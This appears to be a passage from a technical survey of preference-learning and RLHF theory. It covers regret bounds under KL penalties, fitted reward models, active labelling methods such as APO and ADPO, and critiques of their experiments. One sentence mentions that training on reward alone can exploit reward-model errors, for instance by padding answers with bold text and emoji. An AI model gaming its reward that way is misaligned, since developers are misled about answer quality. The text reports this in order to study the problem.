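samples on some problem. The two terms are equal at ε = 1/η, so the penalty speeds up learning only once the required accuracy is finer than 1/η.

### η in place of 1/Δ

The bounds with a penalty closely resemble the gap-dependent bounds for ordinary regret, with η in the place of 1/Δ:

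| | Gap Δ, no penalty | Penalty with parameter η |
|---|---|---|
| Regret for K options | K × log T / Δ | ηK × (log T)² |
| √(KT) rate returns at | Δ = √(K/T) | η = √(T/K) |
| Errors with little effect | Below Δ: no loss | Below about 1/η: loss of order ηe² |
| Origin | A property of the problem, usually unknown | A setting that the developer chooses |

With either a gap or a penalty, errors in the estimated rewards hardly matter below a certain size. A gap has this effect because every suboptimal response is worse than the best by at least the gap. The penalty smooths the choice between responses, so a small error shifts their probabilities slightly instead of reversing the decision.

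The important difference is in the last row of the table. The bound with η holds for every set of rewards, including exact ties, so it is a worst-case guarantee for the regularized objective. A developer can make the bound as small as desired by strengthening the penalty, which means lowering η. But this changes the task without making people's preferences any clearer, and when η is very small the learner only has to copy the reference model.

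### Regularized and ordinary regret

All the logarithmic bounds in this section compare the learner with the regularized optimum, which itself chooses inferior responses. Measured by reward alone, that optimum loses g / (1 + exp(ηg)) per round in the two-response example:

| η | Loss per round, reward gap 1 | Loss per round, reward gap 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.048 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.038 |
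| 20 | 0.000000002 | 0.012 |
| 100 | practically 0 | 0.0000045 |

At η = 1 and a gap of 1, a learner whose regularized regret is 14 over a million rounds therefore loses about 269,000 in ordinary reward. The learner from the earlier two-option example, which knows the gap, loses about 65 on the same problem. Even at η = 5, the regularized optimum loses about 6,700. Ji, Zhao and colleagues and Wu, Thareja and colleagues both point out that the faster rate applies to a different objective.

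Weakening the penalty reduces this loss quickly if the gap is large. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that, in tasks with many steps, the reward lost by the regularized optimum falls exponentially as the penalty weakens, at a rate that depends on the smallest gap between the best action and an inferior one. A developer who knew Δ could set η to about log T / Δ. With K responses and a uniform reference, the regularized optimum would then choose each inferior response with probability at most about 1/T. The bound for KL-UCB would become K/Δ up to logarithmic factors, which is the ordinary gap-dependent rate.

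If the gap is unknown, the penalty gives no such advantage. With a uniform reference, ordinary regret is at most the regularized regret plus T × log K / η. The regularized regret grows with η while the second term shrinks, and the two balance when η is near √(T/K). Their sum is then of order √(KT) up to logarithmic factors, the same worst-case rate as without a penalty.

Whether regularized regret is the right measure depends on why the developer wants a penalty. Zhao and colleagues give two reasons in their 2024 and 2025 papers. Training on reward alone can damage abilities that the model acquired earlier, and it can exploit errors in the reward model, for instance by filling answers with bold text and emoji. If staying close to the reference model preserves abilities that the reward does not measure, the regularized optimum is a sensible target. The risk of exploiting reward errors justifies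 a penalty during training but not in the final measure of success, because the regret in these theorems uses the true reward, which has no errors to exploit. That risk should also shrink as comparisons accumulate. A developer who uses the penalty only for that reason should therefore judge the result by ordinary regret and weaken the penalty as the estimates improve.

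## Proofs for a fixed budget of comparisons

A team that fits a reward or preference model to n paid comparisons before release needs low simple regret, which is the loss of the policy it finally chooses. Simple regret falls as 1/√n in the worst case and exponentially in n on a problem with fixed gaps.

### Both rates from one bound

Suppose again that response A beats response B with probability ½ + Δ. The team collects n duels between them and releases the response that wins more often. By Hoeffding's inequality, it picks B with probability at most exp(−2nΔ²). That mistake costs Δ on the preference scale, so

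expected simple regret ≤ Δ × exp(−2nΔ²)

For a fixed gap, this bound falls exponentially as n grows. For a given n, it is largest where its derivative with respect to Δ is zero, which gives 4nΔ² = 1, or Δ = 1/(2√n). At that gap the bound is about 0.3/√n. It is lower on either side because mistakes become less likely as the gap grows and add less regret as it shrinks.

| Duels n | Bound at Δ = 0.1 | Bound at Δ = 0.01 | Worst gap | Bound at the worst gap |
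|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.014 | 0.0098 | 0.05 | 0.030 |
| 1,000 | 0.0000000002 | 0.0082 | 0.016 | 0.0096 |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 0.0014 | 0.005 | 0.0030 |
| 100,000 | practically 0 | 0.00000000002 | 0.0016 | 0.00096 |

With 1,000 duels, a gap of 0.1 makes an error almost impossible, while a gap of 0.01 is close to the worst case. (Hoeffding's inequality is loose there. The actual chance of picking B is about 26 percent, not 82, which makes the expected loss about 0.0026.)

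The same formula gives the budget for a target loss of 0.001. A team needs about 230 duels if it knows the gap is 0.1, and about 11,500 if it knows the gap is 0.01. If it knows nothing about the gap, it needs 92,000. If it knows the gap is below 0.001, it needs none, because either response meets the target.

The learner does not need to know the gap Δ. It does not decide when to stop exploring, and a simple count of wins achieves both rates. Knowing Δ would help only the person who sets the budget.

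### Worst-case bounds for fitted reward models

With many prompts, the learner fits a reward function to all n comparisons at once. *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons* (Chen and Tan, 2024) describes the standard worst-case result, which Zhu, Jordan and Jiao proved in 2023 for rewards that are a weighted sum of known features. They showed that choosing the best response under a plain maximum-likelihood fit can fail. They instead used pessimism, where the learner judges each policy by the least favourable reward function that still fits the data. This prevents the learner from choosing a response that the data barely cover just because its reward was overestimated by chance. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is then of order √(log(1/δ)/n), which they proved is nearly optimal in the worst case. The average loss over all runs, including those where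 this bound fails, is of order √(log n / n).

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, compare two ways of using the same data under a KL penalty. The first fits a reward model and then optimizes the policy against it. The second, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the reward model. It uses the formula for the regularized optimum in reverse:

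r(a) = (1/η) × log(π*(a) / ref(a)) + a constant for each prompt

Substituting this into the log-loss leaves only the policy's own probabilities to fit, since the constant cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. Nika and colleagues assume Bradley-Terry preferences, a linear reward with d_R features, a policy whose log-probabilities are linear in d_P features up to normalization, and an optimizer that finds the exact solution. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the loss in ordinary reward is at most:

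| Method | If the true reward is linear | Additional loss if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, then policy | KL/η + √(d_R/n) | A constant that more data cannot remove |
| DPO | KL/η + η × d_P/n | A term that shrinks as the penalty weakens |

Here KL is the distance from the reference model to the best policy without a penalty. For DPO, a weaker penalty reduces the first term and increases the second. Setting η to √(n/d_P) balances them, so both fall like √(d_P/n). The comparison therefore depends on whether the reward or the policy needs more features.

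The table also shows a faster rate for DPO at a fixed penalty, because its second term falls like 1/n, but this difference probably comes more from the proofs than from the methods. The later bound by Wu, Yang and colleagues for a single maximum-likelihood reward fit also falls like 1/n on the regularized objective, though with a factor exponential in η.

All these results depend on coverage, meaning how much the compared responses differ in each direction of the feature space. Nika and colleagues measure it as roughly one divided by the square root of the smallest such variation. If annotators compared answers that differ in length but hardly ever in politeness, this number is very large, and the data provide little information about the value of politeness. Pessimism protects against such gaps in the setting of Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, but Nika and colleagues point out that neither of their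 two regularized methods has this protection.

Even with good coverage, the worst-case rate is slow. For a reward model with d_R = 4,096 features trained on n = 30,000 comparisons, √(d_R/n) is about 0.37 before constants, which is more than a third of the reward range of 0 to 1.

### How RL-LOW weights comparisons

Chen and Tan asked how fast the loss falls on one given problem. Their algorithm, RL-LOW (reinforcement learning with locally optimal weights), uses the same linear rewards and a fixed dataset:

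1. For every pair that annotators compared, it computes the share of duels that each response won. It clips shares that are too extreme for the known range of rewards, −L to L.
2. It converts each share p into log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which under Bradley-Terry estimate the difference between the two rewards.
3. For any two responses to the same prompt, it writes the difference between their features as a weighted sum of the differences between compared pairs. Among all possible sets of weights u, it picks the one that minimizes the sum of u²/N, where N is each compared pair's share of the dataset.
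4. It applies these weights to the log-odds, which gives an estimated reward difference, and selects the response that does at least as well as every other.

Suppose annotators compared summaries A, B and C equally often and each summary has its own free reward. The learner can estimate the reward difference between A and C directly, or indirectly by adding the differences between A and B and between B and C. The indirect estimate combines two noisy estimates, so it has twice the variance. The best weights are two thirds for the direct estimate and one third for the indirect one. The minimized sum, which Chen and Tan call γ, is then 2, compared with 3 for the direct duels alone. For this pair, the whole dataset is in effect as informative as n/γ = n/2 direct duels, although only n/3 of the duels were between A and C.

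The weights differ for every pair, but they have a closed form, so the learner does not need to search for them. The closed form also shows that all the estimates come from one weighted least-squares fit to the log-odds. The estimates are therefore consistent with one another, so if A comes out ahead of B and B ahead of C, A also comes out ahead of C.

The method suits data in which annotators judge the same pair many times. Many preference datasets contain only one verdict per pair, so every observed share is 0 or 1, and clipping turns it into log-odds of −2L or 2L. With rewards between −5 and 5, a true difference of 1 would produce an average estimate of 4.6. Chen and Tan's theorem avoids this problem because each compared pair keeps a fixed fraction of the data as n grows, so the number of duels per compared pair also grows.

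### The hardness parameter H

Chen and Tan summarize the difficulty of a problem in one number:

H = max γ / Δ², over all prompts and all inferior responses

Here Δ is the reward gap, and γ belongs to the comparison between that response and the best one. For sufficiently large n, the expected simple regret of RL-LOW is at most

exp(−n / (C × H))

where C depends only on the range of rewards. H therefore combines the clarity of people's preferences with the coverage of the dataset. For summaries with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and equal numbers of duels, H is 2, because B has a gap of 1. If 98 percent of the duels had been between B and C, and 1 percent each between A and the other two, γ would be about 50 and so would H. The team would need 25 times as many comparisons to learn the same preferences.

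If the dataset contains no duels with A, γ does not exist. Chen and Tan prove that in such cases no learner's loss can shrink to zero on every set of rewards, because two different sets would produce identical data but require different choices.

RL-LOW also has a worst-case bound of order 1/√n that holds for every n. Its leading factor depends on γ and related coverage terms but not on the gaps. The proof repeats the maximization from the two-response example, with n/γ as the effective number of duels. RL-LOW therefore achieves both the exponential rate and the 1/√n rate without knowing any gap. The exponential rate is harder to get from pessimistic fitting, because its user must choose the failure probability δ in advance, and making δ as small as exp(−n/H) would require knowing H.

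The lower bound has the same form. Chen and Tan start from a problem in which one inferior response is at least four times as hard to rule out as any other. They change the rewards just enough to make that response the best, which raises H by a factor of at most eight. For large n, any learner's expected losses on the two problems add up to at least exp(−n/(C' × H)), where C' is a different constant. Such pairs exist for every value of H, so no learner can replace H in the exponent with a smaller power of H on all problems.

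The two bounds have the same form, but for rewards between −1 and 1, the constants in their proofs differ by a factor of more than a million. Even with H = 2, the upper bound would need over ten million comparisons to become useful, although in Chen and Tan's simulation RL-LOW overtakes pessimistic fitting after about 150. The theorem shows how gaps and coverage affect the rate, but it cannot be used to choose a labelling budget.

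Chen and Tan also protect annotators' privacy by adding random noise to each win share, so that changing one person's answer hardly affects the final policy. For a pair with m duels, the added noise shrinks like 1/m while sampling error shrinks like 1/√m, so with large datasets H and the form of the exponential rate stay the same. Wu, Thareja and colleagues instead reverse answers at random, which makes every answer less informative however large the dataset is.

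### One near-tie

H is a maximum, so a single prompt can determine it, however rarely that prompt occurs and however little regret a mistake on it would cause.

Suppose a dataset covers 1,000 equally common prompts, each with two responses and an equal share of the duels, so that γ is 1,000 for each. The reward gap is 1 on 999 prompts and 0.001 on the last. That last prompt raises H from 1,000 to a billion. If C = 1, the bound exp(−n/H) is still almost exactly 1 after 20,000 comparisons, so it is uninformative.

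An intermediate step in Chen and Tan's proof gives a much better answer. Before they simplify it, their bound is a sum over prompts and inferior responses:

Σ (share of the prompt) × Δ × exp(−nΔ²/γ), leaving out constants

In the example, the 999 clear prompts together contribute about 0.000000002 to the loss. The near-tie contributes about 0.000001, since even a policy that always gets it wrong loses only 0.001 on one prompt in a thousand. The final policy is therefore close to optimal, and H describes only how fast the remaining loss of about one millionth disappears.

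The near-tie also raises the n at which the theorem starts to apply. "Sufficiently large n" means large enough for the bias in the log-odds to fall below half of every gap. Since the bias falls like 1/√n, the required n grows like 1/Δ² (the paper has 1/Δ, but its bound on the bias implies 1/Δ²). The theorem does not cover exact ties, because Chen and Tan assume that each prompt has a single best response.

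### Active Preference Optimization

A team can also improve coverage by choosing what to label. In *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) first show what can go wrong when a team draws prompts at random, using an example where rewards depend on two features. On all prompts but one, the better response has more of the first feature and the same amount of the second. On the remaining prompt, the better response has somewhat less of the first but much more of the second.

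With a million prompts and 10,000 labels, there is at least a 98 percent chance that the sample contains only ordinary prompts and that annotators always favour the better response. In that case, the reward model puts all its weight on the first feature and chooses the wrong response on the unusual prompt, which loses about 14 reward units.

The reward gap in this example is equally large on every prompt, so clear preferences alone do not prevent the failure. How serious the failure is depends on how loss is measured. Das and colleagues use the loss on the worst prompt, whereas Chen and Tan use the average loss over prompts, which is about 0.000014 here. The worst-prompt measure would suit a developer who worries about rare but dangerous requests.

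Their algorithm, Active Preference Optimization (APO, not to be confused with APPO), refits the reward model after every label. It then searches all prompts and pairs for the one whose reward difference is most uncertain, and asks for that comparison next. The final policy uses the average of all the fitted models. After T labels, its loss on the worst prompt is at most of order

d × √(κ/T)

leaving out logarithms and factors for the size of the reward weights. Earlier work by Mehta and colleagues had κ in place of √κ. For rewards between −5 and 5 this reduces the factor from about 22,000 to about 150. With ten features the bound still requires more than two million labels to bring the loss below 1.

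Das and colleagues believe that the factor √κ is unavoidable when loss is measured in rewards instead of win probabilities, but do not prove it. GINOP's cumulative regret has no κ in its leading term, which suggests that the factor is avoidable for some measures of loss.

APO's bound does not use the gaps, but it can still guarantee that the policy is right on every prompt if every inferior response is worse than the best by at least Δ. The loss on any prompt is then either zero or at least Δ, so it must be zero on all of them once the bound falls below Δ. This takes about d²κ/Δ² labels. The weakness of this argument is that APO reduces uncertainty everywhere to the level required by the prompt with the smallest gap, even where the better response is already clear.

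### Learning only the sign of each preference

Zhao and Jun (2026) remove this waste in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*. Their learner has to find out which response people prefer in every pair from a fixed pool, but it does not need to know by how much.

For each pair, the learner keeps a confidence interval for the reward difference. Suppose one interval runs from 1 to 5 and another from −0.4 to 0.6. Methods that reduce overall uncertainty would label the first pair next because its interval is wider. But its sign is already clear, while the second pair could still go either way. Zhao and Jun's greedy algorithm labels the pair with the largest value of

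half the width of the interval − |estimated difference|

which is −1 for the first pair and 0.4 for the second.

An example with d pairs shows how many labels the greedy algorithm can save. Labels for one pair give no information about the others, and the reward difference is ε for one pair and 1 for the rest. A method that only tries to reduce the largest uncertainty needs on the order of d/ε² labels, because it labels every pair as often as the hardest one requires. The greedy algorithm needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 200 labels instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

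The main theorem is about a second algorithm, which works in rounds. It removes a pair from consideration once the estimated difference is clearly larger than the current precision, then doubles the precision for the rest. With probability at least 1 − δ, it gets every sign right. The leading term in its number of labels is, up to logarithms,

ρ* = min over allocations of labels, max over pairs, of γ / (reward difference)²

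Here γ plays the same role as in RL-LOW but also accounts for how informative each label is under the logistic curve. H describes the difficulty of an existing dataset, whereas ρ* describes the best dataset the learner could have collected. ρ* also includes every pair in the pool, not only those that involve a best response. Zhao and Jun include every pair because a reward model should also rank the second-best answer above the third.

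The paper proves that no method with the same guarantee can do much better than ρ*. If reward differences are at most 2, the leading term is within a factor of about 1.2 of the lower bound, again ignoring logarithms and absolute constants. If they are at most 5, the factor is about 19.

The other terms are less favourable. The algorithm needs a warm-up phase to get a first estimate, which it then uses to choose pairs to label. The user must know how flat the logistic curve can get on the pool to set the length of this phase. For 1,000 pairs with ten features, reward differences of up to about 2 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives more than eight million warm-up labels. The algorithm also collects all the labels from its main rounds a second time, because its confidence bound does not allow the choice of pairs to depend on earlier answers. The greedy version needs neither the warm-up nor the second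 set of labels, but it has no comparable general theorem.

Zhao and Jun describe their label bound as the first problem-dependent one in active preference learning. That is fair for a fixed pool, but AURORA and APPO already had gap-dependent query bounds for prompts that arrive one at a time.

If the algorithm must get every sign right, most labels go to near-ties, where mistakes lose the least reward. A single pair that differs by only 0.01 needs about 10,000 labels. A team that cares about average reward could stop the main algorithm after an earlier round. With high probability, any pairs still undecided would differ by at most twice the current precision.

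### BSAD and batches of answers

Zhang, Wei and Ying (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, find the best policy without fitting rewards. They study multi-step tasks in which each action leads to a new state. Their algorithm, BSAD, starts at the last step, where it runs duels between actions in each state until one beats every other with high confidence. It then moves back one step and repeats this, using the actions it has already identified for the later steps.

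Here a person compares two batches of M attempts each, rather than two single attempts, and picks the batch with the higher average reward. Zhang and colleagues explain the need for batches with an example. One action earns 100 with a probability of 1 percent and slightly less than 1 otherwise. The other always earns 1. The first is almost twice as good on average but loses 99 percent of single comparisons. If the first action usually earns 0.9, it wins about 87 percent of comparisons between batches of 200. The preference gap therefore depends partly on the batch size M.

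To find the best policy with probability at least 1 − δ, BSAD needs a number of attempts of order

h³ × M × S × A³ × log(1/δ) / (Δ × p)²

for h steps, S states and A actions. Δ is the smallest preference gap between batches, and p measures how easily a policy can reach the least accessible state. The person gives only one answer for every 2M attempts, so the number of answers is smaller by that factor.

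In the comparison Zhang and colleagues give, their bound exceeds a gap-dependent bound for ordinary reinforcement learning by a factor of M × A²/p, apart from the different definitions of the gap. They nevertheless conclude that learning from comparisons is not significantly harder than learning from rewards. The theory also assumes a judge who always identifies the better batch, so all the noise comes from the attempts. For language models, S would be the number of possible partial texts, which makes the bound useless as it stands.

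Both BSAD and Zhao and Jun's main algorithm stop once they reach a chosen confidence level, rather than after a fixed number of comparisons. Needing C × log(1/δ) labels corresponds to a failure probability of exp(−n/C) after n labels, the same exponential form as before. But C depends on unknown gaps, so a team with a fixed budget may use it up before the algorithm reaches a decision.

### What a Bradley-Terry fit recovers

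The results on reward models so far assume that Bradley-Terry rewards exist. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the comparisons instead. They prove that minimizing the log-loss finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to people's actual preference probabilities in Kullback-Leibler divergence, averaged over pairs according to how often each appears in the dataset. If the preferences do follow a Bradley-Terry model and the reward class includes it, the fit recovers the preference probabilities on the compared pairs as the data grow.

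When preferences form a cycle, the fitted rewards depend on how often the team labelled each pair. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each time by 73 percent to 27. If the dataset contains the three pairs equally often, the best fit gives A, B and C the same reward and predicts 50 percent for every pair. If it contains very few comparisons of A with C, the fit gives rewards close to 2, 1 and 0. It then predicts that A beats C 88 percent of the time, although C wins 73 percent of the time. More comparisons in the same proportions would not correct either model.

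Pukdee and colleagues identify two properties that determine how many comparisons are needed to fit a target reward, if one exists. These are the margin, which is the size of the reward differences between compared responses, and how well the comparisons connect the responses to one another. The paper concludes that a large margin makes the target reward easier to learn. Connectivity is a form of coverage. If annotators compare A with B and C with D but never compare across the two groups, a model that gives each response its own unconstrained reward cannot rank A against C.

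Developers can sometimes control the margin. Pukdee and colleagues show that if one source writes the winning responses and another independently writes the losing ones, the data fit a Bradley-Terry model exactly. The reward for a response is the logarithm of the ratio between the two sources' probabilities of writing it. If a strong model writes an answer 60 percent of the time and a weak model writes it 20 percent of the time, its reward is log 3, or about 1.1. But this reward measures how the two sources differ, which need not match what readers value.

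### Correct rankings and accurate rewards

A large margin makes it easier to learn which response is better, but not by how much. For two responses under Bradley-Terry, the standard error of the estimated reward difference after n duels is about 1/√(n × p(1 − p)), where p is the better response's chance of winning. The more one-sided the duels are, the smaller p(1 − p) becomes and the less precise the estimate. The two tasks therefore need very different numbers of duels:

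| Reward gap | Duels to name the better response with at most 1 percent error | Duels to estimate the gap with a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3,700 | 400 |
| 1 | 44 | 510 |
| 2 | 16 | 950 |
| 3 | 12 | 2,200 |
| 5 | 10 | 15,000 |

At a gap of 5, the better response wins all ten duels more than 90 percent of the time. When it does, the ranking is clear, but the log-loss keeps falling as the estimated gap grows, so no finite estimate minimizes it unless rewards are bounded.

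The same distinction applies to RL-LOW, whose estimated reward differences have an error of order √(γ/n) however large the gaps are. Only the choice of the best response improves exponentially with n.

How accurate the rewards must be depends on how the policy uses them. A system that generates several drafts and shows the one with the highest reward uses only the order of the rewards. The regularized optimum depends on the differences between rewards, and small errors in those differences cause a loss proportional to the square of the error. In the earlier example with two responses and η = 1, the average loss after n duels is about 1/(2n) for any gap that the duels can measure. After 1,000 duels, the loss is about 0.0005 whether the rewards differ by 0.1 or by 2. A team training a regularized policy therefore cannot stop labelling a pair just because the winner is clear.

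## Experiments with simulated comparisons and language models

Testing both rates requires varying the gap and the number of rounds separately. A plot of regret over time for one problem can show whether regret levels off, as the gap-dependent rate predicts. It cannot test the worst-case rate, because the gap that causes the most regret shrinks as the number of rounds grows. For the two-option learner that is given the size of the gap, this hardest gap is about 0.02 at 10,000 rounds and 0.0026 at a million. Testing the worst-case rate therefore requires trying many gaps for each number of rounds and recording the highest regret.

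The candidate rates would then be easy to tell apart, because increasing T from 10,000 to a million rounds multiplies log T by 1.5, √T by 10 and T^(2/3) by about 22.

The experimenter also has to control what information the learner is given. A learner like APPO, which needs the gap to set its threshold, can perform very well with the right value but lose a constant amount per round with the wrong one, so a fair test would run it with both.

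### Simulated duels

Saha and Gaillard compared Versatile-DB with four older dueling algorithms, including RMED, on problems with ten options. They gave each option a strength θ and let option i beat option j with probability θ(i) / (θ(i) + θ(j)), which is the Bradley-Terry model with log θ as the reward. Their four main problems have these preference gaps:

| Problem | Strengths | Gaps of the other nine options | Sum of 1/Δ, leaving out ties |
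|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | One at 1, nine at 0.5 | All 0.167 | 54 |
| Easy | Five at 1, five at 0.5 | Four at 0, five at 0.167 | 30 |
| Medium | Three at 1, three at 0.7, four at 0.4 | Two at 0, three at 0.088, four at 0.214 | 53 |
| Hard | 1, 0.9, 0.8 and so on down to 0.1 | From 0.026 to 0.409 | 95 |

Versatile-DB generally had the lowest regret on all the test problems, averaged over 20 runs, though the double Thompson sampling algorithm came close on some. Regret was highest on Hard, as expected from the sum of 1/Δ. But the sums for Trivial and Hard differ by less than a factor of two, which is a narrow range for testing how regret depends on the gap. Easy and Medium each have several options tied for best, so they have no Condorcet winner and the gap-dependent theorem does not cover them.

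Versatile-DB's win over RMED is surprising, since no consistent learner can do better than RMED on a fixed problem as T grows. The runs may have been too short for RMED's advantage to appear. Twenty runs are also too few to reveal rare failures. If one run in a thousand goes badly wrong, there is a 98 percent chance that none of the 20 does.

The main plots show regret only against time, but a second set of runs changes the gaps by a known factor. In these runs, Saha and Gaillard reversed each verdict on Medium and Hard with a probability of 20 or 40 percent. This shrinks every gap to 0.6 or 0.2 of its size, so under the gap-dependent rate, regret in long runs should rise by a factor of 2.8 or 25. They report that regret rose significantly for every algorithm and that Versatile-DB still did best. Comparing the increases with the predicted factors would roughly test the rate. The random reversals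 do not test the guarantee against an adversary, who would choose which verdicts to reverse.

Ben Yahmed and colleagues tested GINOP with 30 options over 2,000 rounds and averaged the results over 20 trials. They used three kinds of reward function: linear in ten features, a standard bumpy test function that the learner models with a kernel, and a cosine function for comparison with neural-network methods. Across the three settings, GINOP had lower regret than the earlier algorithms except MR-LPF, a kernel method that did about as well.

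The main figure again plots regret against time. Ben Yahmed and colleagues attribute the difference to the curvature constant κ, which makes most of the older algorithms explore too much. MR-LPF also avoids κ, so its good result supports this explanation. But the runs are too short to test GINOP's theorem. For ten features, its regret bound includes a term of order 1,000 × κ, which is more than any learner could lose in 2,000 rounds, whatever the range of rewards, ignoring constants and logarithms. A more direct test would widen the range of rewards, so that κ rises from 4 into the thousands, and check whether GINOP's regret in long runs stays about the same.

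Wu, Yang and colleagues likewise compared how regret grew over time in their simulation of greedy sampling, using a single penalty strength. A worst-case test requires searching for the gap with the highest regret, which only Ji, Zhao and colleagues did. But their learner received direct rewards, so the same search remains to be done for duels.

### ADPO

The best-known test of these ideas on a language model is ADPO, the practical version of APPO. Ji and colleagues started from a version of Mistral-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, that had learned to follow instructions but had received no preference training. They used about 62,000 prompts, each with two answers and a label for the preferred one. Ordinary DPO trains on every label. ADPO goes through the same pairs in batches and decides for each one whether to look up the label:

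1. It computes the difference in reward between the two answers. As in DPO, the reward comes from how much more likely the current model is to write an answer than the reference model.
2. If the difference is small, it looks up the label.
3. If the difference is large, it uses its own prediction as the label. This is called a pseudo-label.
4. It updates the model on the whole batch, treating both kinds of label alike.

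ADPO used a threshold Γ of 1.5 for the reward difference, so it looked up a label whenever the model gave its predicted winner a probability below 82 percent.

The printed formula reverses this rule. It has ADPO request a label when the difference is at least Γ and use a pseudo-label when it is smaller, while the text says that the method requests labels for pairs on which the model is unsure. The results match the text, because a higher threshold led to more labels. Before training, the model is identical to the reference model, so every reward difference is zero and ADPO would never request a label under the printed rule.

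Ji and colleagues evaluated the models on six standard benchmarks: ARC (science questions), TruthfulQA (questions that tempt a model to repeat common falsehoods), Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to), GSM8k (school mathematics), HellaSwag (choosing the best continuation of a text) and MMLU (exam questions in many subjects). The scores are percentages:

| Model | Labels | ARC | TruthfulQA | Winogrande | GSM8k | HellaSwag | MMLU | Average |
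|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0 | 58.28 | 40.36 | 76.40 | 27.90 | 80.72 | 60.10 | 57.29 |
| DPO, stopped early | 35,700 | 60.24 | 41.41 | 77.27 | 30.17 | 82.28 | 60.23 | 58.60 |
| DPO, all labels | 62,000 | 60.58 | 41.88 | 77.19 | 29.72 | 82.34 | 60.22 | 58.66 |
| ADPO | 32,000 | 61.26 | 45.52 | 76.64 | 28.51 | 83.21 | 58.89 | 59.01 |

ADPO used 52 percent of the labels and scored 0.35 points higher on average than DPO did with all of them. It did worse than DPO on Winogrande, GSM8k and MMLU, and its MMLU score was lower than before preference training. Ji and colleagues suggest overfitting and unstable training as reasons. Some of the differences may also be due to chance. With 1,319 test questions, a single GSM8k score has a standard error of about 1.2 points, which is as large as ADPO's deficit there.

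The higher average depends entirely on TruthfulQA. On the other five benchmarks, ADPO averages 61.70 and DPO 62.01.

The row for DPO stopped early is the most important comparison, because it shows the effect of buying fewer labels without active selection. Ordinary DPO gained 1.31 points with 35,700 labels and 1.37 with all 62,000, so a team could have saved over 40 percent of the labels and lost 0.06 points. The last 26,000 labels change these benchmark scores too little to show whether a method has replaced them well.

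### The threshold and the pseudo-labels

Ji and colleagues repeated the training with other thresholds:

| Threshold Γ | Looks up the label if the predicted winner's chance is below | Labels | TruthfulQA | GSM8k | Average of all six | Average without TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 73% | 16,000 | 48.41 | 20.39 | 58.12 | 60.06 |
| 1.3 | 79% | 24,000 | 47.56 | 24.41 | 58.59 | 60.80 |
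| 1.5 | 82% | 32,000 | 45.52 | 28.51 | 59.01 | 61.70 |
| 1.8 | 86% | 43,000 | 43.20 | 29.26 | 58.80 | 61.92 |

"Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries" concludes that ADPO is not very sensitive to the threshold, because it beats DPO on average at thresholds of both 1.5 and 1.8. But ADPO's average score varies by 0.89 points across thresholds, which is about two thirds of DPO's total gain from preference training. At the two lower thresholds, the model was worse at school mathematics than before preference training. With fewer real labels, TruthfulQA scores rose and the average of the other five benchmarks fell.

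The sweep also illustrates the problem of not knowing the gap. Finding the best threshold requires training with several values and comparing the results. Ji and colleagues could do this without extra expense because all the labels already existed. A team paying for each label would have to buy at least the 43,000 labels needed for the highest threshold, more than DPO used when stopped early.

APPO doesn't use pseudo-labels. Ji and colleagues also tested a version of ADPO without them, which skips the pairs that the model predicts with high confidence. With 38,000, 40,000 and 43,000 labels, this version's average scores were 58.46, 58.44 and 58.50, all slightly below that of DPO stopped early, which used fewer labels. Choosing which pairs to label therefore brought no visible benefit by itself, and ADPO's higher average came from adding pseudo-labels. A run that labels randomly chosen pairs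 and uses pseudo-labels for the rest would test whether the choice of pairs to label matters at all.

Pseudo-labels also change what the model learns. Suppose the model correctly predicts that answer A has an 82 percent chance of beating answer B. Real labels would favour B in 18 percent of such cases, which would keep the estimated reward difference near 1.5. A pseudo-label always favours A, so it pushes the difference higher. If the model is confidently wrong about a pair, the pseudo-label strengthens the mistake, and ADPO does not collect the real label that would correct it.

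ADPO also measures uncertainty only by the size of the estimated difference between two answers, whereas APPO's measure shrinks as judgements accumulate. The correct estimate for two equally good answers is zero, so ADPO keeps classifying such pairs as uncertain however much it has learned. It therefore uses many of its labels on near-ties, where a mistake matters least.

Ji and colleagues state that their theoretical analysis does not apply directly to ADPO. The experiment also does not measure regret, because ADPO works with existing pairs of answers and never chooses what to show a user. The benchmarks measure whether the model's answers are correct, not whether people prefer them.

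The labels also probably did not come from people. Ji and colleagues describe them as human preferences and call the dataset Ultrachat-binarized, but they also say it is the one used to train the chat model Zephyr-7b-beta. Zephyr's developers trained it on a dataset called UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4's ratings of each answer. If this is the same dataset, ADPO reduced the number of labels needed from another language model, and the result may not carry over to human annotators, whose answers vary more.

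### Active Preference Optimization

Das and colleagues compared random selection with a practical version of APO, which requests labels for the pairs with the most uncertain reward differences. To save computation, they measured this uncertainty only from the features of the pairs labelled so far, not from the labels. This version could therefore choose every pair before anyone labels any of them. It improves coverage, but it cannot move labels from clear pairs to close ones, as a learner that adapts to the gaps would.

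In the first experiment, GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, wrote continuations of film reviews, with the goal of a positive tone. A separate classifier scored the texts, and the more positive text in each pair always counted as preferred. With about 250 labels from a pool of 5,000 pairs, APO produced a more accurate reward model than random selection did with 2,000. Das and colleagues then trained language models using reward models built from about 500 labels for APO and 2,000 for random selection. The language model trained with APO wrote the more positive text in about 60 percent of cases.

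An eightfold reduction in labels is impressive, but the classifier makes this setting unusually easy. It always labels a given pair the same way, so the preference gap is 0.5 for every pair, however similar the two scores are. One label is enough to determine the preference for a pair, so the experiment removes the noise that makes small gaps require many labels.

The second experiment used Anthropic's dataset of human judgements on helpful and harmless answers, together with Gemma-2b, a model with about two billion parameters. A larger reward model served as the source of the true rewards. Das and colleagues sorted the pairs by the difference in reward between the answer that the annotator chose and the one that the annotator rejected:

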